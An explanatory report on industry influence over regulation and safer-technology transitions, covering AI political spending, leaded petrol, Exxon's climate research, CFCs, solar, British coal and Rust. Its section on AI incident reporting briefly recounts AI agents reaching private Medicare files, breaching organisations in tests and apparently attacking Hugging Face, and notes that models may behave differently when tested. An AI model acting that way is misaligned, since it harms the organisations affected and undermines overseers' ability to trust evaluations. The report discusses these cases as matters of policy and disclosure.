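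On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The British match makers, by contrast, wanted a law that bound their rivals too.

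### How much influence does money buy?

Political spending is easy to count, but its influence is harder to measure because nobody can see what the law would have been without the money. In 2013, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a demanding standard for alleging regulatory capture. The accuser should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended that shift and worked to bring it about. The Ohio bribery case comes close to meeting this standard, but most accusations about AI don't, partly because people disagree about what the public interest requires.

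Research on lobbying gives mixed results. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy disputes in Washington for a 2009 book. The side with more money won only slightly more often, but policy stayed the same on most issues, which favored those who preferred the existing rules. In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported in 2016, a campaign group asked congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend if the office knew the visitors were donors. This is good evidence that donations buy access, but not that they change votes.

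In 2019, Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated how lobbying affected the emissions bill of 2009. They used share prices to work out which companies expected to gain or lose from the bill, and concluded that lobbying had reduced its chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 per cent. That is a large effect for a single bill, but with a 55 per cent chance of passing, the bill might well have failed even without lobbying.

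Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of their races in November, but many of them were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Graham's defeat doesn't prove that AI money is useless, because it was part of a national swing that gave Democrats victories in Texas as well as South Carolina (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). Public First can't take much credit for that swing, and most of its own Republican candidates in close races also lost.

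The losses show that money couldn't rescue a candidate when voters disliked both her party and AI. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and ballot measures against data centres passed in 40 of 41 places, by Stan's count. NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, who expects members of Congress to be much more afraid of opposing voters than of pro-AI spending.

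Anger about data centres won't necessarily lead to laws about AI safety, though. A legislator can satisfy those voters by opposing a data centre. Safety rules for AI models are more technical and attract less attention, which gives organised companies the advantage Olson described. AI developers provide few of the local jobs and have none of the unions that gave coal support in both parties, so each network set up one spending arm for Republicans and another for Democrats.

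A spokesman for Leading the Future said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". That threshold makes a strict federal law easy to stop, but a bill to override state AI laws would normally need 60 votes too. If neither side can reach 60, the laws in California and New York stay in force. Public First wants roughly that outcome, and Leading the Future spent its money to prevent it.

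A pre-emption vote in the next Congress would measure influence better than the number of funded candidates who won, especially if members who received money voted differently from similar members who didn't. In one early case, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, but he then endorsed state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

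## Who holds the evidence of harm

A company that makes a dangerous product can also delay its replacement by controlling what others know about the danger. It has the factory records and test results, and often pays for much of the research. The makers of leaded petrol and their scientists dominated research on its health effects for about forty years, and some drivers could still buy it until 2021. AI developers also hold most of the evidence about their own models, but they have published much more of it than the makers of leaded petrol did.

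### Why doubt is worth paying for

Suppose a product earns its maker $100 million a year more than a safer substitute would. Nobody is sure whether it is harmful, but if it is, it does $500 million of damage a year to other people. A ban makes sense once the chance of harm passes 20 per cent, because the expected damage is then more than $100 million. If the government waits until it is 95 per cent sure of the harm, the product stays on sale while the evidence builds up. Each extra year of doubt is worth $100 million to the maker, so it can afford to spend a lot on research and publicity that make the question look unsettled.

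The maker can make a product look safer than it is by choosing which studies to publish, without faking any results. Suppose the product is harmful and each study has an even chance of detecting the harm. Independent scientists carry out two studies and publish both. The maker carries out eight and publishes only those that find no harm. On average, five of the ten studies find harm, but readers see only one of those, along with all five that don't.

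Requiring the maker to prove safety might delay a harmless and useful product for years. Who should carry the burden of proof depends on how bad it would be to allow a harmful product or delay a safe one, and how easily people could undo each mistake.

### Why petrol companies chose lead

In 1921 General Motors was looking for a way to stop engine knock, in which fuel ignites at the wrong moment and wastes power. Its researchers found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped it. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) dates the additive's first use in motor fuel to 1922.

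People had known since Roman times that lead damages the nervous system. The European Environment Agency describes an alcohol additive that was equally effective and that experts judged cleaner. Industry executives claimed that leaded petrol had no alternative, but *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) calls this false. But lead did have commercial advantages. Less than one part in a thousand was enough, while alcohol had to make up around a tenth of the fuel. General Motors could also patent the use of lead, whereas anyone could distil alcohol.

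In 1924, workers making the additive at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and have convulsions, and five of them died. The manufacturers suspended sales the following spring. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, worried more about exposure on the streets than in factories. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he warned in April 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed.

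The US Public Health Service held a one-day hearing on 20 May 1925. One of its officials had earlier opposed a government investigation because it might take a year, and had recommended relying on the industry for data. After the hearing, a committee examined 252 drivers, garage workers and others. It reported in January 1926 that it had no good grounds for a ban, but asked for longer studies because slow poisoning might not show up in a few months. Sales resumed, and the government never carried out the longer studies.

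### Robert Kehoe's standard of proof

Robert Kehoe was chief medical adviser to the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey had set up to sell the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead. He also ran an industry-funded laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. In 1925 he argued that only facts about harm should count, not guesses. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes how this became a system of voluntary self-regulation by the lead industry.

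Kehoe's rule required critics to prove harm with data, and treated an inconclusive result as a reason to keep selling leaded gasoline. But the industry had most of the money for research and controlled access to the most heavily exposed workers. The European Environment Agency says there was virtually no independent research for several decades.

Kehoe found lead in workers who didn't handle the additive, and in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. But the workers were also exposed to lead at the plant, and the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, so neither group could show what was natural. He still held this view in 1966, when he told a Senate hearing, in testimony quoted by the Cry Wolf Project, that there was no evidence of danger to public health.

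Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth, challenged the idea that the lead typically found in people's bodies was at a natural level. He had needed an extremely clean laboratory to measure ancient rocks, because modern lead contaminated the samples. In 1965 he estimated that Americans typically carried about 100 times as much lead as they would without industrial pollution. Measurements of Greenland ice layers later confirmed that lead in the air had risen sharply. Because Patterson worked outside medicine, he didn't depend on the lead industry for patients or laboratories. But some of his funding came from the American Petroleum Institute, which stopped supporting him.

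### How lead came out of petrol

By the early 1970s, American cars were emitting about 200,000 tons of lead a year. Bridbord and Hanson, two young employees of the new Environmental Protection Agency, drafted the first federal limit on lead in petrol meant to protect health. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline* (2009), they say that the lead industry had been the main funder of research on lead's health effects and could stop scientists from publishing without its approval. As a result, most published studies of leaded petrol favoured the industry, and Hanson struggled to find scientists who would support a limit in public. A lobbyist for a lead additive manufacturer also offered him a job at a much higher salary.

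Some of the industry's scientific objections were sound. The EPA's first proposal, in February 1972, relied on weak data linking lead in the air to lead in people's blood. The agency rewrote its case to argue that lead from exhaust settled in dust and soil near roads and that children swallowed it. The industry was much less accurate when it warned that the rule could close as many as 50 refineries. Only one small, old refinery blamed its closure on the rule.

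The EPA issued the limit in December 1973, after a court gave it 30 days to decide. The rule aimed to cut lead emissions from cars by 60 to 65 per cent by 1980. The Ethyl Corporation sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the rule. The judges rejected Kehoe's standard and decided that the agency could act on a significant risk without proof of actual harm.

Leaded petrol declined partly because of health research and partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which car makers chose to meet new limits on other pollutants. A separate EPA rule therefore required almost lead-free petrol for cars with converters. Even without a health limit, leaded petrol would have declined as older cars wore out, though more slowly.

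The strongest evidence of harm at ordinary exposures came after the first limit. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman compared 58 schoolchildren who had high levels of lead in their baby teeth with 100 whose levels were low. The high-lead group scored about four points lower on IQ tests, although none of the children had obvious lead poisoning. Two psychologists with ties to the lead industry later accused him of misconduct. A university panel cleared him, but criticised how he had described his methods. In *The Case of Deborah Rice*, Needleman (2008) wrote that scientists who find a danger in a valuable chemical should expect public attacks or removal from government review panels.

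The Nation (2000) estimated that leaded petrol had exposed about 68 million young American children to toxic levels of lead between 1927 and 1987, though the total depends on what counts as toxic. Angrand and colleagues report that nearly 80 per cent of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in the late 1970s. By the early 1990s, fewer than 5 per cent did. The average for the whole population is now below 1 microgram, but scientists know of no safe level.

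Bans on lead in paint and plumbing also contributed to this fall. In Christchurch, New Zealand, blood lead fell between 1978 and 1984 even though the amount of lead in petrol stayed the same. But an earlier review of 17 studies on five continents found that lead in petrol and lead in blood usually fell closely together.

In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, 99 years after the additive went on sale. Some small aircraft still use leaded fuel. Control of the evidence explains the delay well up to the 1960s, when almost nobody outside the industry was studying the problem, but it explains the later decades poorly. Needleman's results were public in 1979, yet many European countries were still phasing out leaded petrol around 2000, and many African countries did not finish until about 2006.

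### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Exxon didn't have the same control over climate research, because university and government scientists were studying it too. The company's own work was still good. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications by company scientists. Twelve of these, dated between 1977 and 2003, contained 16 temperature projections in total. Exxon's scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

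Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the warming that followed, up to 2019 in most cases. They counted a projection as accurate if it differed from the observed warming by no more than the margin of error. They also tested how much warming each model projected for a given rise in greenhouse gases, to avoid penalising a good climate model for a bad guess about how much fuel people would burn.

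| | Accurate on warming over time | Accurate after allowing for greenhouse gas levels |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 projections | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| Grouped into 12 graphs and tables | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |

The often-quoted range of 63 to 83 per cent is the share of Exxon's warming projections that were consistent with later temperatures, and doesn't measure how close each one came. Projections with wide margins of error pass this test more easily. Supran and colleagues measured closeness with a skill score, which gives 100 per cent to a perfect projection and zero to one that does no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's 16 projections averaged 67 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for 18 academic and government projections. On average, Exxon's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, and the independent scientists expected 0.19°C.

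Company scientists also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, the UN's climate panel announced that it had detected a human effect.

Exxon's public statements cast doubt on climate science. An internal memo from 1988 proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. Yet none of the projections by the company's own scientists allowed for the possibility of no human-caused warming.

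ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. Its spokesman, Todd Spitler, told reporters that "those who talk about how 'Exxon Knew' are wrong in their conclusions". According to Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming*, he said that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that its research had led to nearly 150 papers, including more than 50 publicly available, peer-reviewed ones. Common Dreams reported that he also accused critics of presenting "well-intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign.

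The company has other points in its favour. *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* notes that Exxon won a court case in New York in 2019, although that case was about what it had told investors. In a follow-up to their earlier study, Supran (2017), Supran and Oreskes analysed 1,448 advertisements. They found the pattern of doubt in advertisements by Mobil and the merged company, but Exxon and Mobil were separate firms until 1999. Oreskes had also once done three and a half hours of paid work for a law firm that represents opponents of the oil companies.

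ExxonMobil's reply is a good answer to the charge that it hid its climate science, since five of the 12 documents were published papers. But it doesn't explain why two chief executives dismissed climate models in general when their own company's models had worked well. Secrecy can't explain much of the delay in climate policy, because the same findings were available from independent scientists. By publicly expressing doubt, a company with expertise may have done more damage than it did through secrecy, but nobody has measured how much.

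### What the tobacco lawsuits revealed

Lawsuits against tobacco companies produced clearer evidence of deception. Independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the early 1950s. Internal documents later showed that the companies had confirmed the danger in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". Much of this came out in the 1990s, when American states sued to recover the cost of treating smokers. The companies settled in 1998 and agreed to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years.

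*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, draws on the histories of tobacco, energy and the early internet. It argues that tobacco companies could mislead the public because they knew more about the risks and nobody made them share what they knew. It says that frontier developers now have the fullest information about their models, and recommends outside checks, whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system. The report states that it doesn't mean to suggest AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies.

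### How much of the AI evidence companies control

Companies dominate AI model development more than they dominate AI research. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60 per cent a year earlier, but universities still produced the largest share of the most-cited papers. Nur Ahmed and colleagues found in 2023 that 38 per cent of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 had at least one industry author, compared with 22 per cent in 2000.

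The share of papers understates the companies' advantage. Before a model's release, outsiders can test it only if the developer lets them. After release, anyone can question a chatbot, while the public had no similar way to examine a tetraethyl lead plant. Still, only the developer can see how all its customers use the model, or what its agents do inside the company.

If AI companies were using this advantage to overwhelm regulators with technical material, their comments on proposed rules might show it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal rules and requests for information. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as comments from businesses. University comments cited about eight times as much research. About half of business comments cited the business's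 own work, but other groups cited their own work about as often.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone. This is evidence against companies flooding regulators with research, but not against their withholding evidence, because a company that kept its findings to itself would also cite very little. The study's business group included firms of every kind, and comments are only one route to influence, alongside lobbying and testimony to Congress.

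### How soon the public hears about AI incidents

Delays in reporting incidents are a more direct sign of control over evidence. Months passed between an OpenAI agent's access to Australian Medicare files and its disclosure. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

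A delay like this could mean that a company kept quiet or that it took a long time to notice. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) gives an example of slow detection. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, but OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, even though the evidence was in its records. To tell concealment from slow detection, outsiders need to know when the company found out, as well as when the incident happened.

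California's 2025 law requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a developer might not have to report an agent that reads private files.

### A weaker version of the same mechanism

AI developers have been much more open about danger than the lead or tobacco companies were. They publish system cards, which describe what a new model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. A month later Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and both companies have promised to let outside evaluators work inside them.

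AI companies often describe the risks of AI more strongly than governments do. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra a critical cybersecurity risk while the American government was trying to overturn state AI laws. Such warnings can also serve a company's interests, by advertising how powerful its models are or by encouraging rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Even so, they give the public a reason to ask for regulation, whereas Kehoe's testimony was meant to prevent it.

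The burden of proof has changed less. No general American law requires a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Developers still choose most of the tests and decide how much of the results to publish. Everything a company publishes can therefore be honest and still leave out the test that would worry people most.

Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that AI models can often detect when they are being tested, so a model might behave well in a test and badly in use. Kehoe could have found the truth about lead by choosing a better comparison group, but an AI developer might run careful tests, publish all of them and still underestimate the danger. Forcing companies to disclose what they know would not fix this, because the missing evidence doesn't exist yet.

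AI looks like a weaker case of the same mechanism. Companies control much of the evidence and others have to prove harm, but there is no sign that the leading developers have campaigned to deny the risks. That conclusion could change, because internal documents can take a long time to become public. Exxon's scientists warned its managers about global warming in 1977, but journalists did not publish the company's internal memos until 2015.

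## How some blocked transitions were completed

Countries have almost stopped making CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and Britain no longer burns coal for electricity. Solar power and programming languages that prevent common security flaws are spreading quickly but have not finished replacing older technologies. In all four cases, the safer option spread once it became good value for buyers or rules and taxes limited the old one.

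### A sceptic's challenge

In 2025 the AI researcher Abram Demski listed his priorities for AI safety in *Here’s what seem like priorities to me after listening to the recent Dwarkesh podcast*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One was to develop safer AI technology that companies might choose to adopt. A reader replied that it would be very hard to make such technology competitive enough. Another asked whether any society had deliberately developed a slightly less competitive technology that worked on a different principle from a harmful one, and then replaced the harmful one with it.

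The sceptic cited the billiard ball as a false precedent. Plastic balls spared elephants, but they replaced ivory ones because they were far cheaper. The sceptic thought societies usually do better by making the existing technology less dangerous, restricting it, or using an alternative that can already compete.

Governments often make products safer and more expensive, but adding seat belts to a car doesn't change its basic design. The safe strike-anywhere match is closer to a change of design, although it was still the same kind of product. It cost slightly more than the white phosphorus match and needed a law to replace it.

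### Why DuPont stopped defending CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were themselves a safer substitute. A General Motors laboratory developed them in the 1920s to replace the poisonous or flammable gases used in early refrigerators. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluid for electronics. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that by the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

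In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where they release chlorine. The chlorine breaks down ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. One chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules because the reactions don't use it up.

DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health, but it asked Congress to wait two or three years for the research. It also warned that businesses connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans. Some of its customers didn't wait, including Johnson Wax, which dropped CFCs from its sprays in 1975. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. Giving up these uses was cheap because a pump spray or a roll-on deodorant did the same job.

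Refrigerators and air conditioners needed a chemical to replace CFCs. DuPont's scientists had found several candidates by the late 1970s, but the company stopped funding the work in the early 1980s. New estimates of ozone loss were lower, and the Reagan administration was unlikely to impose more rules. The substitutes would have cost several times as much as CFCs, so nobody would have bought them.

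The aerosol ban also gave American manufacturers less reason to defend CFCs. It left them with spare capacity, which kept them from raising prices, and after inflation the price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. By the mid-1980s DuPont made little money from its main CFCs. In Arrow's terms, the replacement effect was weak because substitutes would displace little existing profit.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. In September 1986 the company announced that it would support an international limit.

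Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's commercial interests were essential to this decision. Without a treaty, the company expected strict American rules that would not bind its European competitors. Substitutes were likely to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFCs, and only a few large firms had the skill to make them. Refrigerator makers could accept the higher price because the coolant was a small part of their costs. A DuPont manager quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* said that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

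Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s. The treaty restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed out and provided for a possible ban on importing their goods made with CFCs, so a country had little to gain by refusing to join.

DuPont still opposed going further. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the evidence did not show "the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to Greenpeace's critical case study *Du Pont*. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

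Heckert said that the company had simply followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe think that DuPont had really decided in 1986, when its managers came to see substitutes as the future of the business. Their account explains why DuPont could change its position so easily, but the new findings best explain why it did so that month.

In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Developing countries had pointed out that rich countries used more than 80 per cent of CFCs, so the agreement included a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. DuPont didn't get everything it wanted, because the US Congress taxed the extra profits that manufacturers could make from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes it planned to sell.

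### Were the substitutes ready before the treaty?

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared CFC emissions with and without cooperation between countries and concluded that the Montreal Protocol had a real effect. This counts against the possibility that the treaty only confirmed what manufacturers were going to do anyway, which could be the case if they already had good substitutes in 1987. Some economic models predict that countries will sign only treaties of this kind, since nobody can force them to accept a costly one.

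Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, looked for that effect in patents. She counted the American patents that mentioned each of the 14 chemicals experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. She compared these counts with those for air pollutants that have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Few patents mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and the number wasn't rising. Between 1988 and 1992, each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than the comparison group would suggest, an increase of almost 400 per cent on the earlier average of 5.4.

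That figure counts some patents several times, because about 40 per cent of them mention more than one of the chemicals. When Dugoua counted each patent once and compared the total with a mix of pollutants that matched its earlier trend, she found 84 extra patents a year, an increase of about 135 per cent. This smaller figure is safer to rely on.

Patents rose gradually after governments signed the treaty, and the increase became statistically clear only in 1989. This suggests that companies had not finished their research earlier and kept it secret until the treaty created a market. If they had, patents should have jumped as soon as governments signed, because each company would have feared that a rival would file first. Frieherr's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* describes "a very hot race" between large companies and start-ups after the treaty.

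The substitutes were partly ready. Chemists had known about this family of molecules since the 1930s, and factories already made one of them, HCFC-22, in large quantities. But for most of the others, nobody knew enough about how toxic they were, how to make them cheaply, or how to adapt existing equipment to use them.

An important weakness of Dugoua's estimate is that it includes the effect of anything else that influenced CFCs but not the other pollutants after 1987, such as the scientific findings of March 1988. She found a similar rise in patents for substitutes that consumers never encountered, which suggests that public pressure was not the main cause. But the 1988 findings also made stricter laws more likely, and her method can't separate that effect from the treaty's.

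The first treaty to limit CFCs required only a cut that industry thought it could manage. As companies developed substitutes, further cuts looked cheaper, and governments agreed to a full ban. World production and use fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade.

The new coolants meet most of the sceptic's challenge, because they cost more than CFCs and companies developed them to avoid a harm. But they were close chemical relatives of CFCs and worked on the same principle. Electronics companies made a bigger change by washing circuit boards with water or redesigning production so that the boards needed no cleaning. They did this without waiting for DuPont, which lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

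A company that profits from a safer technology can later obstruct an even safer replacement. The HFCs that replaced CFCs in car air conditioners do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut them as well. Chemours, which DuPont split off in 2015, had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the next generation of coolants. According to The Intercept (2018), it sought the US Environmental Protection Agency's help to hold off alternatives that were better for the environment.

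### How solar panels became cheap

Solar panels work on a different principle from coal plants, and for decades their electricity was much more expensive. Governments paid people to use them anyway. The argument for these subsidies depends on the experience curve, a pattern in which the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever made doubles. The cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent per doubling since the 1970s.

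Suppose panels cost $1 per watt when the industry has made 1 gigawatt in total, but buyers will pay only $0.50. The table shows how the cost falls at two rates.

| Total made so far | Cost per watt if it falls 20% per doubling | Cost per watt if it falls 10% per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 2 gigawatts | $0.80 | $0.90 |
| 4 gigawatts | $0.64 | $0.81 |
| 8 gigawatts | $0.51 | $0.73 |
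| 96 gigawatts | $0.23 | $0.50 |

At the faster rate, panels reach $0.50 soon after 8 gigawatts. A government that paid the difference between cost and price until then would spend about $1.1 billion. At the slower rate, it would keep paying until 96 gigawatts and spend about $7.9 billion. The government has to start paying before it knows whether the subsidy will be a bargain or a very expensive mistake.

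The curve also doesn't prove that making more panels lowers their cost. The graph would look the same if university research made panels cheaper and people then bought more of them.

Japan began a large solar research programme in 1974, after the oil crisis, mainly for energy security. From 1994 it also helped homeowners pay for rooftop panels. Germany created a much bigger market with a law in 2000 that guaranteed panel owners a high price for their electricity for 20 years. Other electricity customers paid most of the cost. Chinese companies built factories to supply that demand, with help from their government. China introduced a national guaranteed price for solar power in 2011 and soon became the largest market as well.

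In *Demanding Innovation*, Gerarden (2022) estimated how subsidies to buyers affected the amount of solar capacity installed between 2010 and 2015, when the price of panels fell by 75 per cent. He modelled how the main manufacturers compete on cost and decide when to invest in more efficient panels, which need less material to produce the same power. He estimated that without subsidies, buyers would have installed 51 per cent less capacity even if manufacturers had made the same improvements. The figure rose to 78 per cent when he accounted for manufacturers having less reason to improve their panels.

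Other countries received much of the benefit of Germany's spending. Gerarden estimated that German subsidies prompted innovation that led to extra solar capacity, 86 per cent of it outside Germany. This helped the climate but not German manufacturers, several of which went bankrupt.

These results are good evidence that subsidies increased the use of solar power, but weaker evidence that they caused most of the fall in its cost. Better efficiency explained only 3 to 32 per cent of the fall in manufacturers' costs in those years. Cheaper silicon and Chinese support for factories also mattered. The study starts in 2010, so it leaves out the earlier Japanese and German programmes, which may have mattered more because the industry was smaller then.

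In the discussion under Demski's post, the sceptic said solar provided only about 2 per cent of the world's energy. Another reader answered that renewables, including wind and water, provided around 40 per cent in the European Union, a figure that fits electricity but not energy as a whole. The research group Ember reported that solar supplied 8.8 per cent of the world's electricity in the first half of 2025. At its recent rate of growth, it should supply roughly a tenth in 2026. But electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so solar's share of the total is still about 2 per cent.

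Solar power is the best example of governments supporting a less competitive technology that works on a different principle. But it has spread fastest since it became cheap, and so far it has mostly met new demand. It shows that long-term support can make a safer technology competitive, but not that a society will replace a harmful technology with one that stays more expensive.

### What closed Britain's coal plants

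Coal's share of British electricity fell from about 40 per cent to zero in twelve years. Several changes affected coal at once, and each altered the effect of the others. Green and Staffell (2021), in *The contribution of taxes, subsidies and regulations to British electricity decarbonisation*, separated their effects for 2012 to 2019, when annual emissions from electricity fell by two thirds.

Suppose that closing coal plants alone would save 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, a carbon tax alone would save 20 million, and both together would save 40 million. The separate savings add up to 50 million, more than the combined total, because a tax saves less when fewer coal plants are left. If the closures come first, they save 30 million and the tax adds 10 million. If the tax comes first, each saves 20 million. Averaging the two orders gives 25 million for the closures and 15 million for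 the tax, which add up to 40 million. This average is the Shapley value from game theory.

Green and Staffell applied the method to 14 changes, which took 16,384 runs of a model of the British grid. These were the main effects on the amount of electricity generated from coal and gas in 2019, in terawatt-hours:

| Change since 2012 | Coal | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| Coal plants closed or converted to burn wood | −48 | +31 |
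| Higher carbon prices | −32 | +30 |
| Gas became cheaper relative to coal | −21 | +23 |
| More wind and solar power | about −16 | about −31 |

Wind and solar power replaced about twice as much gas as coal. They were still important for the climate, and offshore wind alone saved 13 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. But the switch away from coal depended heavily on gas plants that Britain already had.

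Pollution rules had the largest effect at first. A European law against acid rain gave coal plant owners until the end of 2007 to choose between fitting equipment to remove sulphur and closing after a limited number of operating hours. Owners of about 6 gigawatts of British coal plants chose closure, which had to happen by the end of 2015. At least two companies were still planning new coal plants at the time, so it is reasonable to credit these closures to the sulphur rule rather than climate policy.

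Another 10 gigawatts of coal plants met the sulphur rule but closed between 2012 and 2019. Green and Staffell count these closures as a separate change, although they think carbon prices and competition from renewable power probably contributed. Their method may therefore understate the carbon price's effect.

The carbon price rose from £7 to £37 a tonne, partly because Britain added its own tax to the European price in 2013. The rise added £18 per megawatt-hour, or about 40 per cent, to the wholesale price of electricity. But coal and gas became cheaper at the same time, so the price of electricity ended up close to its 2012 level. The tax might have been harder to keep if customers had seen its full effect on their bills.

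Coal also had fewer defenders in Britain than in Germany or the United States. By 2012 Britain imported most of the coal it burned, and its last deep mine closed in 2015. Most of the power companies that owned coal plants also owned gas plants or wind farms. In 2015 the government promised to end coal power by 2025, and it later brought the date forward to 2024. But coal supplied only about 2 per cent of electricity by 2019, so the deadline mostly made sure the last plants closed.

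The size of the fall in emissions depends partly on how they are counted. Green and Staffell attribute 10 million tonnes of the annual saving to plants that switched from coal to wood, assuming that new trees absorb the carbon released by burning old ones. Critics dispute this assumption because a forest can take decades to grow back. Importing electricity also cut Britain's emissions by 37 million tonnes over the seven years but added about 9 million tonnes in neighbouring countries.

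Britain's coal exit is an example of the sceptic's preferred approach, in which a government restricts the harmful technology and lets existing rivals replace it. It is a poor answer to the sceptic's challenge, because gas plants were already competitive and nobody developed them as a safer replacement for coal.

### Programming languages that prevent security flaws

Much of the world's most important software is written in C or C++, languages that leave programmers to manage memory themselves. A programmer can easily write code that reads past the end of a piece of data, or that keeps using memory after releasing it. Attackers use these mistakes to steal information or take over a machine. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 let an attacker send a website a very short message, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and ask for it back. The site would return the message along with whatever came next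 in its memory, which might include passwords.

Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each said that about 70 per cent of their serious security flaws were memory errors. Languages such as Java have prevented most of these errors since the 1990s, but they manage memory while a program runs, which makes them too slow or unpredictable for many operating systems and browsers. Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015, does most of its checks before the program runs. It is about as fast as C++, so programmers no longer have to give up much speed for safety.

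Google has written much of Android's new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. Memory errors made up 76 per cent of Android's security flaws in 2019, 24 per cent in 2024 and less than 20 per cent in 2025. The number of memory errors found each year also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share did not fall only because other flaws became more common.

Android improved this much even though Google left most of its old code in place. Programmers find and fix errors over time, so old code tends to have fewer left. Google's engineers estimated that five-year-old code had 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer memory flaws per line than new code. A company can therefore gain most of the benefit by changing only how it writes new code. Coal plants are different because they don't get cleaner as they age.

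Google also reported in 2025 that it had to undo Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and that the Rust changes spent 25 per cent less time in review. This gives a company a reason to switch even if it cares little about security. Google's programmers may have used Rust for easier tasks, though the company tried to allow for this by comparing changes of similar size.

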